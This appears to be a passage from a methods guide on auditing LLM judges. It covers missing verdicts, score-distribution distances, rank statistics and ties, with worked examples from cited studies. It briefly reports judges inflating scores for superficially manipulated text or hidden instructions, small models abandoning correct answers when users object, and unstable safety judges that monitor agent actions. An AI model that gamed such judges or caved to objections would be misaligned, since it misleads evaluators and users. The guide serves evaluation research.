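*No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026) studied whether small models abandon correct trivia answers when a user objects. A judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, labelled each answer CORRECT, INCORRECT, RETRACTED or UNCLEAR. In the first pilot run, the program recorded 190 answers as CORRECT, 10 as RETRACTED and none as INCORRECT or UNCLEAR. It also reported that the small model had answered every question correctly before the user objected.

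The researchers knew this was impossible, because they had read transcripts in which the model gave wrong answers. The parser checked each reply for "CORRECT" before checking for "INCORRECT". Since "INCORRECT" contains "CORRECT", the parser recorded every INCORRECT verdict as CORRECT. The researchers fixed the parser by testing for "INCORRECT" first and matching only whole words.

All 200 replies had produced a permitted label, so the validity rate was 100%, but the distribution of verdicts exposed the bug. An auditor can look for the same warning signs: a label that never appears although some items plainly deserve it, or an accuracy that is implausibly high for the model. Running the parser on a few dozen replies labelled by a person, with at least one for every permitted verdict, also helps.

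Aamir and Bin Adil had saved the transcripts, so they only had to repeat the judging, which took minutes. An auditor who also saves the judge's raw replies can fix a parser bug and rerun the parser on them without calling the judge again.

### When failure depends on the item

Failures that happen at random reduce the sample but don't bias the mean. Often, though, failures depend on what the judge is reading. In the JudgeSense relevance test, which uses passages about COVID-19, one judge declined a quarter of the items, while another declined none when given identical prompts. Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that a program that silently drops refusals will lose the most sensitive topics first.

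The code fences in the Devstral test also varied with the rubric and the type of comparison. The parser rejected 188 of 306 replies under a neutral rubric, but only 23 of 306 under a stricter one that asked the judge to declare a tie unless one answer was materially better. The neutral-rubric rejections covered 22 of the 102 comparisons between identical answers and 166 of the 204 between different ones. Comparing the rubrics using only the replies that parsed would therefore have meant comparing them on very different sets of items.

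A simple check is to compare the baseline scores of items that failed and items that survived. In the eight-answer example, A, B and C had a baseline mean of 3.0 and the other five had a mean of 7.0, so the intervention removed the weakest answers. Length, language and topic are worth checking in the same way. Similar averages in both groups are reassuring, but the failures may still depend on something the auditor hasn't measured.

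### Bounding the missing scores

In the example, the mean appears to rise by 1.5 points, from 5.5 at baseline to 7.0 for the five surviving scores. Comparing each surviving score with its own baseline removes this false rise and gives a change of zero. But that result covers only D to H and doesn't show how the altered judge would score A, B and C.

If the intervention affects whether the judge answers, analyzing only the answered items means selecting them by an effect of the intervention. Pairing doesn't solve this problem, so Bellibatlu and colleagues also report worst-case bounds.

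To bound a mean score, the auditor fills every gap first with the lowest possible score and then with the highest. In the example, the surviving scores add up to 35, so filling the gaps with 1 gives (35 + 3)/8 = 4.75, and filling them with 10 gives (35 + 30)/8 = 8.125. The true mean for all eight answers lies between these values, assuming each missing answer has a score on the scale. The change from the baseline could therefore be between a fall of 0.75 and a rise of 2.625, so even its direction is unknown.

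The distance between the bounds is the share of missing scores times the length of the scale, here 3/8 × 9 = 3.375 points. If 99% of calls are valid, the distance shrinks to 0.09 points. To keep it below 0.2 points, the margin in the equivalence test described earlier, at least 97.8% of calls must be valid. The bounds cover only the uncertainty from missing scores, not the additional uncertainty from sampling the items.

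### A safety judge with two flip rates

Weng and colleagues tested judges that read a record of an AI agent's actions and a safety policy, then answer "safe" or "unsafe". They reworded the policy without changing its meaning, counted how often the verdict changed, and subtracted the noise floor to get an excess flip rate. Three of the four main judges returned a readable verdict on every call, but Gemini-3-Flash did not, even with up to two retries.

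The researchers gave Gemini 300 items. On 55 of them, the reruns under the original policy were unreadable, so there was no baseline. The other 245 items had three rewordings each, giving 735 comparisons. Gemini's reply to the reworded policy was unreadable in 153 of these. The excess flip rate was 7.6% among the remaining 582 comparisons, but it rises to 26.6% if all 153 unreadable replies count as flips.

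Even this range is too narrow. If none of the 153 failures counts as a flip, the rate falls to about 6%. Both published figures also leave out the 55 items with no baseline. Counting their 165 comparisons as flips too would raise the upper figure to about 40%, if the rerun rate stayed the same.

How to count an unreadable reply depends partly on what the system does with it in use. If the system blocks the agent whenever it can't read a verdict, a failure has the same effect as "unsafe", so it changes the outcome only for agents that the judge had previously called safe. An auditor who knows the system's rule can calculate the rate of changed outcomes under it and report that rate with the two extremes.

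The choice also affects the study's overall ranking. Weng and colleagues combine three measures into a Policy Invariance Score from 0 to 1, where higher is better:

score = 1 − 5 × [0.4E + 0.3(1 − R) + 0.3U]

E is the excess flip rate, with negative values set to zero. R is the share of flips that go the expected way, from unsafe to safe, when the policy becomes more lenient. U is the share of all flips that happen on clear-cut items when the policy's meaning stays the same. Negative scores are set to 0. The researchers chose the weights by judgement and set the multiplier at 5 so that the worst result would come out near zero.

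For Gemini, R was 1 and U was about 0.29. The score is 0.41 with E at 7.6% and 0.03 with E at 26.6%. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.28, so Gemini looks better or worse than DeepSeek depending on how the failures are counted. The paper says in one passage that Gemini is the least stable judge across the whole range, which is wrong, and later says that the order can change. The calculation also uses the same U for both values of E, although adding 153 flips would change U too.

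The researchers propose a reporting form, the Judge Card, with fields for the number of unreadable items and comparisons, the results under both ways of counting, the method of enforcing the format, and the parsing and retry rules. A reader can use these to recalculate the result under a different rule.

### Testing a change in the validity rate

A validity rate needs a confidence interval, like any other estimate. The exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) interval works for small samples and for rates close to 100%. If 5 of 8 replies are valid, the 95% interval runs from about 24% to 91%. If 6 of 300 calls fail, the failure rate is 2%, with a 95% interval from about 0.7% to 4.3%.

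If none of n independent calls fails, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. This is called the rule of three, and it approximates the calculation used earlier for the copy test. If 300 calls all succeed, the failure rate could still be about 1%, which would mean 10,000 failures a month at a million calls a month. Running 30 items ten times each doesn't count as 300 independent calls.

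To compare the validity rate before and after an intervention, the auditor should use McNemar's test, which pairs each item's two results and uses only the items whose validity changed. Suppose that, out of 300 items, 15 return a valid verdict only at baseline and 3 only under the intervention. If the intervention made no difference, each of these 18 items would be equally likely to change in either direction. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 15 to 3 would then be 0.0075, so the fall in validity is very unlikely to be noise. Aamir and Bin Adil used the exact form of this test to compare different kinds of user objection.

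In the eight-answer example, three items lost their verdicts and none gained one. The p-value is 2 × (½)³ = 0.25, which isn't significant even though more than a third of the scores are missing. An auditor should still report the bounds, because the missing scores could hide a large change whether or not the test detects a fall in validity.

### What a high validity rate leaves open

The validity rate is 100% in four of the five altered columns of the eight-answer example. One of these four is the column of bunched scores, where detecting the loss of discrimination requires separate tests.

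A judge can also meet the required format every time and still choose badly. Usami and colleagues made 2,910 calls to a version of Qwen3.5-35B, and every one returned valid JSON. But in the part of the benchmark that tests whether answers follow precise instructions, Qwen with the stricter rubric chose the benchmark's preferred answer in only 58 of 154 calls. With the neutral rubric, gpt-oss-20b chose the preferred answer 98% of the time, but the researchers excluded it because 33 of its 612 replies were invalid.

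## Measuring whether the scores have moved

After accounting for missing verdicts, the auditor can compare the remaining scores. A paired measure compares each item's altered score with its baseline score. A distributional measure compares how many items received each score before and after the intervention, regardless of which items. The two kinds can give completely different results. When answers A and H swap scores in the eight-answer example, both answers' scores change but the distribution stays the same.

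In the formulas below, each of n items has a baseline score x and a score y under the intervention, both whole numbers from 1 to K. The share of items with score k is p(k) at baseline and q(k) under the intervention. The share with a score of k or less is F(k) at baseline and G(k) under the intervention.

### Comparing each item with itself

The simplest paired measure is the average change per item:

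mean paired difference = (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − xᵢ)

The mean paired difference is in points on the judge's own scale, so anyone who uses the scores can interpret it. However, rises and falls cancel in this average. The mean absolute paired change, (1/n) Σ |yᵢ − xᵢ|, avoids this by ignoring the signs. When A and H swap scores, the mean paired difference is 0 but the mean absolute change is (7 + 7)/8 = 1.75.

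The standardised mean difference (SMD) divides the change in the mean by the typical spread of the scores, which lets an auditor compare judges that use different scales:

SMD = (ȳ − x̄) / √((s_x² + s_y²)/2)

Here x̄ and ȳ are the two means, and s_x and s_y are the two standard deviations. For the uniform rise, the SMD is 1/2.45 = 0.41. The same one-point rise would give a larger SMD if the answers were closer to each other in quality, because their scores would be less spread out. An intervention can also increase the SMD by shrinking the spread. When the scores bunch, the mean rises by 0.625 and the SMD is 0.36, but dividing by the baseline standard deviation alone gives 0.26. The auditor should therefore report the change in points as well.

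The usual significance tests are the paired t-test and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. The Wilcoxon test drops the items that did not change, ranks the others by the size of their change, and compares the ranks of the rises with those of the falls. The matched-pairs rank-biserial correlation expresses the result on a scale from −1 (every change is a fall) to 1 (every change is a rise). *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) uses this correlation to compare judges with human raters, and treats an absolute value of 0.30 or more as a medium to large effect. It also reports how often the mean difference exceeds 0.2 points on a 1–7 scale. Both figures are needed, because the correlation is 1 whether all eight answers rise or only answer A does.

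### Comparing the two distributions

The Wasserstein distance, W1, is the least average distance that scores must move to turn one distribution into the other. On a whole-number scale it is the sum of the gaps between the two cumulative distributions:

W1 = Σ |F(k) − G(k)|, for k from 1 to K − 1

When both sets contain the same number of scores, the auditor can get the same result by sorting each set and averaging the gaps between scores in the same position.

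The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest of the cumulative gaps, and the total variation distance is half the sum of the differences in the shares:

Kolmogorov–Smirnov = max |F(k) − G(k)|

total variation = ½ Σ |p(k) − q(k)|

The other three measures use the ratios of the shares. In the Jensen–Shannon formula, m(k) is the average of p(k) and q(k).

Kullback–Leibler: KL(p‖q) = Σ p(k) log(p(k)/q(k))

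Jensen–Shannon = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m)

population stability index = Σ (p(k) − q(k)) ln(p(k)/q(k))

Suppose a judge gives every answer a 5. One intervention changes all the scores to 6, and another changes them all to 10. W1 is 1 in the first case and 5 in the second. Every other distance in the list has the same value in both cases, because the old and new scores don't overlap in either.

W1 is the only one of these distances that uses both the order and the spacing of the scores. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance uses their order but not their spacing, so renumbering the scale as 1, 2, 3, 10, 50 would not change it. The other four treat scores as unordered labels. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, chose W1 to compare models' survey answers with people's because a move from "Strongly Agree" to "Agree" should count for less than a move to "Strongly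 Disagree". They divide W1 by its maximum, K − 1, so multiplying their values by K − 1 converts them back to points.

*Speak vs. Know* (2026) points out that this normalised W1 never exceeds the total variation distance. Total variation is the share of scores that must move, and no score can move more than K − 1 points. Normalised W1 can be much smaller than total variation when scores pile up near the middle of the scale. In the bunched column, total variation is 0.75 and normalised W1 is 0.21, because many scores moved but most did not move far.

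### Empty categories and the population stability index

Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite if any baseline item has a score that no altered item has. This is common, since judges often use only a few of the available scores. In the uniform-rise column, no altered answer scores 2 and no baseline answer scores 10, so the divergence is infinite in both directions. Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids the problem by comparing each distribution with the average of the two, and with base-2 logarithms it can't exceed 1.

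The population stability index comes from credit scoring, where lenders use it to check whether new applicants resemble those used to build their model. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) shows that the index equals the sum of the Kullback–Leibler divergences in the two directions, so it also fails when a category is empty. Analysts usually replace the zeros with a small number or merge categories, and the result depends heavily on which they choose. For the uniform rise, the index is 1.78 if zero shares are replaced with 0.0001 and 0.58 if they are replaced with 0.01. Merging the scores into two categories, 1–5 and 6–10, gives 0.064.

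The published thresholds differ as well. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) treats a value below 0.1 as no substantial change and a value of 0.25 or more as a substantial one. *Metric Hub* (2026) sets the upper threshold at 0.2. *An Information-Theoretic Framework* uses 0.02 and 0.10, so a value of 0.064 would count as moderate drift under its thresholds but as no substantial change under those in the 2023 paper.

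No fixed threshold can work for every audit, because the index depends on the number of items and categories. *A critical review* describes earlier studies that made this criticism. For two independent samples of 100 scores from the same ten-category distribution, the index averages about 9 × (1/100 + 1/100) = 0.18, which is already above all three lower limits. Pairing the items reduces this average by an amount that depends on the judge. An auditor who has to report the index should therefore compare it with its value between two baseline runs.

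### Why W1 is never smaller than the change in the mean

The proof takes three steps. First, a score x on a scale from 1 to K equals K minus the number of values k between 1 and K − 1 that are at least x. On a ten-point scale, for instance, a score of 7 has three such values (7, 8 and 9), and 10 − 3 = 7. Averaging over all items gives

mean score = K − Σ F(k)

Second, the altered mean is K − Σ G(k) by the same argument. Subtracting one from the other gives

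change in the mean = Σ (F(k) − G(k))

Third, the absolute value of a sum can't exceed the sum of the absolute values, and the sum of the absolute values is W1. So W1 is at least as large as the absolute change in the mean. The two are equal when the nonzero gaps F(k) − G(k) all have the same sign, meaning the cumulative curves don't cross.

In the bunched column, F is above G for scores 2 to 5, by a total of 1.25, and below G for scores 6 to 8, by a total of 0.625. The mean therefore rises by 1.25 − 0.625 = 0.625, while W1 is 1.25 + 0.625 = 1.875.

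If no item's score falls, the curves can't cross, and W1 equals the mean paired difference. W1 may add information when some scores rise and others fall, but not always. For example, the swap between A and H leaves W1 at 0.

W1 also has an upper limit, the mean absolute paired change. W1 is the smallest mean absolute change that can turn the baseline distribution into the altered one, and the actual changes are one way of doing that.

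### The measures on the eight answers

| Measure | Uniform rise | One answer raised | Two exchanged | Scores bunched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean paired difference | +1 | +1 | 0 | +0.625 |
| Mean absolute paired change | 1 | 1 | 1.75 | 1.875 |
| Standardised mean difference | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0 | 0.36 |
| W1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.875 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Total variation | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.75 |
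| Jensen–Shannon (base 2) | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Kullback–Leibler, baseline from altered | infinite | infinite | 0 | infinite |
| Population stability index | infinite | infinite | 0 | infinite |

The first two columns are identical. Adding a point to every answer and adding eight points to the worst answer both produce the scores 3 to 10, so no distributional distance can distinguish them. The two paired averages can't distinguish them either. The auditor has to look at the individual changes. The largest change is 1 point in the first column and 8 in the second, and the median change is 1 in the first and 0 in the second. A histogram of paired differences makes this easy to see.

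Every distributional distance is zero in the third column, although the worst answer has taken the best answer's score. Of the measures in the table, only the mean absolute paired change detects the swap. It doesn't show whether the order of the answers has changed, which the rank correlations in the next section measure.

In the fourth column, W1 is three times the mean paired difference, which indicates that the distribution has changed in shape as well as in mean. Its standard deviation falls from 2.45 to 0.35. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), which compares simulated business decisions with people's, splits the gap between two distributions into a difference in means and a difference in spread.

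The table omits the column with missing scores, because every measure is zero for the five answers that still have a score.

### Separating W1 from noise

The mean difference between two runs of an unaltered judge averages out to zero because random rises and falls cancel. W1 is never negative, so it averages above zero. If a rerun of the eight answers gives B a 4 instead of a 3 and G a 7 instead of an 8, the mean does not change but W1 is 0.25. W1 between two runs gets smaller with more items but rarely reaches zero.

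*The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) gives an example from survey research. It randomly split people's questionnaire answers into two halves and found a W1 distance of 0.05 between them, with a 95% range from 0.02 to 0.09. Answers simulated by language models had an average W1 distance of 0.19 from the human answers, but the best model settings brought this down to 0.04, no larger than the distance between the two human halves.

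To estimate the W1 expected by chance, *UnpredictaBench* (2026) pools both sets of values, randomly splits the pool into two groups 999 times, and subtracts the average W1 across these splits from the observed W1. This method suits unrelated samples, but in an audit both sets contain scores for the same items. After pooling, one random group could get most of the good answers, so differences between items would count as noise, as in an unpaired t-test.

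The auditor should instead permute the labels within pairs. For each item, the program swaps the baseline and altered scores with probability 1/2, then computes W1 between the two resulting sets. Repeating this several thousand times gives the distribution W1 would have if the intervention had no effect. The p-value is the share of results, including the observed one, that are at least as large as the observed W1. If the set contains several answers to each question, the program should swap the scores for all answers to a question together.

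Eight answers allow only 2⁸ = 256 combinations of swaps, so the p-values can be exact. In the bunched column, 8 of the 256 give a W1 of at least 1.875, for a p-value of 0.03. The same test on the mean paired difference gives a p-value of 0.55, so testing only the mean would miss the change.

For the uniform rise, the results are reversed. Only 2 of the 256 combinations give a mean change as large as one point, so that p-value is 0.008. But W1 equals 1 under every combination, because the two sets always differ by exactly one point at each sorted position, so its p-value is 1. This happens because there is exactly one answer at each score. With ten answers at each, random swaps would give an average W1 of about 0.25, and the observed value of 1 would stand out. Still, W1 is a poor substitute for the mean when every score moves the same way, so the auditor should test both.

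### When scores are already near the top

Scores can't rise above the top of the judge's scale. If the uniform rise in the example happened again, H would stay at 10 and the mean would increase by 0.875 instead of 1.

In the hidden-instruction experiment by Zhou and colleagues, DeepSeek's largest rise in mean score was a little more than twice GPT-5's. But DeepSeek's rise covered 95% of the distance from its original mean to the maximum score, while GPT-5's covered only 29%. Comparing the rises in points may therefore understate the difference between the models, because DeepSeek's scores could hardly have gone higher.

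The choice of scale also affects how far scores can rise. In *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026), GPT-5-mini scored identical answers on thirteen numerical scales, and the researchers converted all the scores to a range of 0 to 100. On Arena-Hard, the mean was 97.4 with a scale from 0 to 5 and 93.3 with a scale from 0 to 10. An intervention could therefore raise the first mean by at most 2.6 points and the second by 6.7. The means differed by 4.1 points even after conversion, so when a new rubric comes with a new scale, an auditor can't simply rescale the old scores and compare them with the new ones. Part of any apparent shift may come from the change of scale.

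People's ratings have the same problem. In *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021), most ratings for repetition were 7, the top score, because most of the summaries contained no repetition.

The auditor should choose enough weak and middling items to leave room for scores to rise, and report the share of items at the top score before and after the intervention. If most baseline scores are already at the maximum, the lack of a rise is almost no evidence that the judge resists manipulation. For interventions meant to lower scores, the auditor needs items with baseline scores well above the bottom of the scale.

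### Whether averaging the scores is legitimate

The mean and W1 both treat the step from 3 to 4 as equal to the step from 8 to 9. But a judge's scores may only be ordinal, meaning that 9 is better than 8 by an unknown amount.

Researchers have argued for decades about averaging such scores. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022) warns that averaging ratings can reverse the true preference between two systems. It cites a 2019 survey in which 31 of 38 papers treated their rating scales as equally spaced and only one justified this. *Batch Evaluation Metrics in Information Retrieval* (2022) points out that numbers can be assigned to ordered labels in infinitely many ways. By contrast, *Crowd-sourcing NLG Data* (2016) reports means and cites several defences of the practice, one of which says researchers may use such methods "with no fear of coming to the wrong conclusion".

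The cumulative curves show whether the dispute matters for the direction of a change in scores. If the curves do not cross, the mean moves in the same direction under every numbering that keeps the scores in order. The uniform rise, for example, remains a rise whatever the size of the steps. If the curves cross, some numberings give a rise and others a fall. Suppose the steps from 7 to 8 and from 8 to 9 each count as three ordinary steps, so that 8 becomes 10 and 9 becomes 13. In the bunched column, the baseline total is then 50 and the altered total is 49, so the mean falls by 0.125 instead of rising by 0.625.

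W1 exceeds the absolute change in the mean only when the curves cross, so a clear excess is a sign that even the direction of the shift depends on the spacing between scores. The auditor can then report how the share of items above each of several cut-offs changed, which requires no assumption about spacing. The median requires none either, but *Batch Evaluation Metrics* calls it a blunt tool when there are few categories.

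*Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (2026) recommends ordinal regression instead. This method assumes that thresholds divide an underlying continuous quantity into scores, and estimates how far the intervention moves that quantity. It is a sound choice for studying the judge itself. But if a leaderboard or a training program averages the judge's raw scores, the change in that average is what affects people, so the auditor should report it too.

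### Studies that test for higher scores after manipulation

Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*, used the SMD to test whether superficial changes raise the scores of peer reviews. They took one human review of each of 300 papers submitted to ICLR 2023 and had GPT-4o score it before and after each change. They also tested their own measure, GEM, which estimates how much one review helps a language model predict another review of the same paper:

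GEM = log P(other review | this review) − log P(other review)

A second model first rewrites both reviews in a standard style, so that shared phrasing doesn't earn a high score.

| Change to the review | SMD, GPT-4o as judge | SMD, GEM |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded by GPT-4o | +0.187 | −0.058 |
| Reworded by Llama 3.1 | +0.104 | −0.107 |
| Meaningless sentences added | +0.105 | −0.063 |
| Every other sentence deleted | −1.290 | −0.401 |
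| Deleted sentences filled in by GPT-4o | −0.417 | −0.308 |
| Replaced by a review based only on the abstract | +0.715 | −0.191 |

The first three changes add no information, but all three raised GPT-4o's scores significantly. GEM's scores did not rise significantly. Adding filler raised GPT-4o's scores only about a twelfth as much as deleting half the review lowered them (see the lower half of the table). The last row is more worrying, because GPT-4o gave much higher scores to reviews by a model that had seen only the abstract than to the human originals. However, GPT-4o's scores agreed more closely than GEM's with an instructor's grades on a separate set of student reviews.

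Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, extended the tests to seven data sets of peer reviews, summaries and answers to questions. The manipulations were rewording, meaningless filler and four kinds of change in tone. They ran a paired t-test for each combination of data set and manipulation, and a metric failed if its mean score rose significantly at the 5% level. The last column counts tests in which the researchers deliberately made the text worse and the score did not fall significantly.

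| Metric | Failed manipulation tests (of 30) | Failed degradation tests (of 37) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 26 | 10 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | 20 | 5 |
| GPT-5-mini as judge | 19 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | 18 | 4 |
| GEM | 7 | 5 |
| Whole-report matching | 0 | 15 |
| Statement matching | 0 | 3 |

The two matching metrics estimate a quantity based on total variation. In whole-report matching, a language model judges whether the text describes the same item as its reference, then whether it describes the same item as an unrelated reference, and the score is the difference between the two results. Statement matching splits the references into separate claims and checks how many of each reference's claims the text supports. Both metrics use Claude Haiku 4.5, which failed 20 tests when it scored texts directly, so how the model was used made a large difference.

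Chance can't explain the judges' failures, as only one or two of 30 tests would fail by chance at the 5% level. The zeros are harder to interpret, because a metric can pass by being noisy. On one set of student peer reviews, meaningless filler raised GEM by 0.06 standard deviations (plus or minus 0.05) and whole-report matching by 0.05 (plus or minus 0.14). The rises were almost the same size, but only GEM failed the test, because its estimate was more precise. Whole-report matching would not have passed an equivalence test with a margin of 0.1. Its 15 failures in the last column, where it missed real losses of quality, fit this explanation. Statement matching missed only 3 of 37 such losses, so its zero failures on the manipulation tests are more convincing.

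The program also kept the original text when it could not generate an altered version. Each such pair counts as no change and pulls the measured effect towards zero.

Some of the degradation results may reflect real improvements in the answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised its scores by 1.18 standard deviations when Claude Haiku 4.5, given little information to work from, rewrote answers to medical questions. The researchers regard this as rewarding superficial text. But a capable model may know the answer to a medical question without any source, so some of the rewrites could have been better than the originals.

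### Applying W1 to estimates of hidden quality

An auditor can also estimate the quality behind the scores and measure distances between the estimates. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, did this with a model from educational testing. In their model, the probability that an item of hidden quality θ gets a score of at least k is

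P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − β_k)))

Here α measures how sharply the judge separates good items from bad, and the threshold β_k is the quality at which an item has a 50% chance of scoring k or more. A lenient judge has low thresholds.

The researchers tested seven models on summaries, dialogues, written answers and images. They first checked whether small changes to the prompt, such as typing errors or synonyms, altered the judges' behaviour. No model was consistent enough on every criterion. They then computed W1 between the distributions of θ estimated from the judge's scores and from people's scores, and found values from 0.15 to 0.61. The researchers preferred W1 to correlation, which ignores the shape of the distributions, and to Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is undefined when the distributions do not overlap.

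Their suggestion that a high W1 can mean the judge is more lenient or stricter than people is doubtful if the model is fitted to each judge separately, as their description implies. A judge that adds one point to every score still divides the items into the same ordered groups, so the thresholds absorb the change and the estimates of θ stay the same. W1 on those estimates would be zero for the uniform rise in the eight-answer example.

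Their first phase used a design better suited to an audit. For each judge, they fitted all the versions of a prompt together, with one θ per item and separate thresholds for each version. If an auditor fits the baseline and intervention scores this way, a general rise in scores will appear as lower thresholds under the intervention.

W1 on hidden quality also does not depend on which item has which estimate. In this study, the distances covered similar ranges for text and images, but the correlation between judges' and people's scores for individual items was between 0.2 and 0.5 for text and close to zero for images. On one image-editing task, some judges' quality estimates levelled off or fell as people's scores rose.

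## Measuring whether the order has changed

The order of items matters whenever people use scores to choose, as when a conference accepts its highest-rated papers. Distances between distributions don't show whether one item has overtaken another, so the auditor compares the items' ranks before and after the intervention, or compares the items two at a time.

### Counting the pairs that trade places

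A pair of items is concordant if the one with the higher baseline score still has the higher score under the intervention. It is discordant if the two have traded places. With C concordant and D discordant pairs among n items, Kendall's tau-a is

tau-a = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Tau-a is 1 if the order is unchanged and −1 if it is reversed. The eight answers form 28 pairs. When A alone jumps from last place to first, its seven pairs become discordant and the other 21 stay concordant, so tau-a is (21 − 7)/28 = 0.50. When A and H exchange scores, the order reverses between A and H and between each of them and the six answers in the middle, which makes 13 discordant pairs and a tau-a of 0.07.

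The pairwise flip rate is D divided by the total number of pairs, which is 25% in the first case and 46% in the second. Without ties, tau-a equals 1 minus twice the flip rate, so the two measures carry the same information, but the flip rate is easier to explain.

Spearman's rho uses the distance d that each item moves in the ranking. Without ties, it is

rho = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

When A jumps to first place, it moves seven ranks and every other answer moves one, so Σ d² = 49 + 7 = 56 and rho is 0.33. When A and H exchange scores, Σ d² = 98 and rho is −0.17. Rho falls further than tau in both cases because it squares the distances, so one long move counts for more than several short ones.

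Both statistics describe the whole list, so one large move in a long list may change them only slightly. If the worst of 100 papers moves to first place and the other 99 keep their order, tau-a is still 0.96 and rho 0.94. Top-k turnover, the share of the original top k items that are no longer in the top k, shows this move more clearly. For k = 1 it is 100% here, because the best paper has lost first place.

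### Why rank statistics miss uniform inflation

If a function g is strictly increasing, g(x) is greater than g(y) exactly when x is greater than y, so applying g to every score leaves all ranks and the order of every pair unchanged. Tau and rho are therefore both 1 for the uniform rise, and they would also be 1 if the intervention doubled or squared every score. A rise shared by every answer can lower tau and rho only if different scores become equal, either because they reach the top of the scale or because of rounding.

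An auditor who reports only a rank correlation would approve a judge that had become much more lenient but still ranked the answers in the same order. The leniency doesn't affect a contest with a fixed number of winners, but it can change who passes when the pass mark is a fixed score.

Statistical software usually prints a p-value next to tau or rho. A small p-value is evidence that the two orders are related, which the auditor already expects. With 100 items and a tau of 0.5, the p-value is tiny even though a quarter of the pairs are in the opposite order. It is more useful to compare the tau between the baseline and altered judges with the tau between two baseline runs. The auditor can also apply Yorke's excess formula to the share of item pairs whose outcome (first higher, second higher or tied) differs between two runs. If 20% of pairs differ between the baseline and altered judges,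 10% between two baseline runs and 6% between two altered runs, the excess is 20 − ½(10 + 6) = 12 percentage points.

### Ties

When the scores bunch, the seven pairs that include H stay concordant and the other 21 become ties. The statistics treat these ties in different ways:

gamma = (C − D) / (C + D)

tau-b = (C − D) / √((C + D + T₁)(C + D + T₂))

T₁ is the number of pairs tied only at baseline, and T₂ is the number tied only under the intervention. Goodman and Kruskal's gamma ignores tied pairs, so it is 7/7 = 1. Tau-a counts all 28 pairs in its denominator, so it is 7/28 = 0.25. Tau-b is 7/√(7 × 28) = 0.50. Rho gives tied items the average of their ranks and takes the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks, which is 0.58.

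| Measure | Uniform rise | One answer raised | Two exchanged | Scores bunched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman's rho | 1 | 0.33 | −0.17 | 0.58 |
| Kendall's tau-a | 1 | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| Kendall's tau-b | 1 | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| Goodman–Kruskal gamma | 1 | 0.50 | 0.07 | 1 |
| Pairs that traded places | 0% | 25% | 46% | 0% |
| Pairs with any change, including new ties | 0% | 25% | 46% | 75% |
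| Top-1 turnover | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Tau-b is 0.50 both when one answer jumps to the top and when the judge stops separating answers and their scores bunch together. An auditor can tell these cases apart using the last two rows on pairs, but not from tau-b alone. In the column with missing scores, the five answers that still have scores keep their order, and every correlation is 1.

Whole-number scores make ties common, and machine-translation researchers have long had to deal with them. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) describes how an annual competition for programs that score translations kept changing its version of tau. The competition used the gamma formula in 2013, counted a tie in a program's scores as an error in several other years, and used tau-b in 2021 and 2022. The choice largely decided which programs did well. GEMBA-GPT-4, which prompts GPT-4 for a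 score, gave equal scores to 70% of the pairs of English-to-German translations. It ranks first of 18 programs under tau-b but 15th under the version that counts ties as errors.

Some of those ties were correct, because human experts had also tied 53% of the pairs, mostly pairs of error-free translations. Deutsch and colleagues illustrate the problem with six translations that people score 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One program returns 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, so it gets one of the 15 pairs wrong. Another returns 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so it misses all six ties. Tau-b is almost the same for both (0.78 and 0.77), and gamma is higher for the second. Deutsch and colleagues recommend pairwise accuracy instead, which is the share of all pairs that a program correctly ranks or correctly ties.

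In an audit, the baseline scores replace the human scores, and pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs whose outcome has not changed. For the bunched scores, it is 25%. Pairwise accuracy can overstate a change if the altered judge uses finer scores, such as 7.5 and 7.6 where the baseline judge gave two 7s. To avoid this, the auditor can treat differences below a threshold as ties. Deutsch and colleagues chose the threshold that gave each program its highest accuracy, but the best threshold for one year's Chinese-to-English data did not suit the next year's, which had far more ties. An auditor should set the threshold from baseline runs before looking at the altered scores.

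Tau-b also has no value when every score in a group is the same, because its denominator is then zero. Programs that average tau-b over many questions usually drop such groups. Deutsch and colleagues showed that this can be exploited. When they rounded one program's scores into a few wide bands, its average tau-b rose sharply because many hard sentences had dropped out. In an audit, an intervention can likewise make a judge give all the answers to some questions the same score, and the average then leaves out the worst-affected questions. The auditor should report how many questions have no tau-b, or use pairwise accuracy, which always has a value.

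### Order within a question

Suppose a judge scores four answers to each of 100 questions. The 400 answers form 79,800 pairs, but only 600 (0.75%) compare two answers to the same question. Suppose an intervention then reversed the order within every question, but answers to easy questions still scored above answers to hard ones. Tau would be −1 within each question, but tau pooled over all 400 answers could be as high as 0.985.

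*Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (DiIanni and Deutsch, 2025) includes two dummy programs that score a translation without reading it. One is given only the original sentence and the other only a human reference translation, so each gives every translation of a sentence the same score and cannot rank them. In pooled correlation with human scores, they still come 13th and 15th of 26 programs, ahead of several that do read the translations. The researchers also added a random amount to all the scores for each sentence, and of the four statistics they tested, only the pooled correlation fell.

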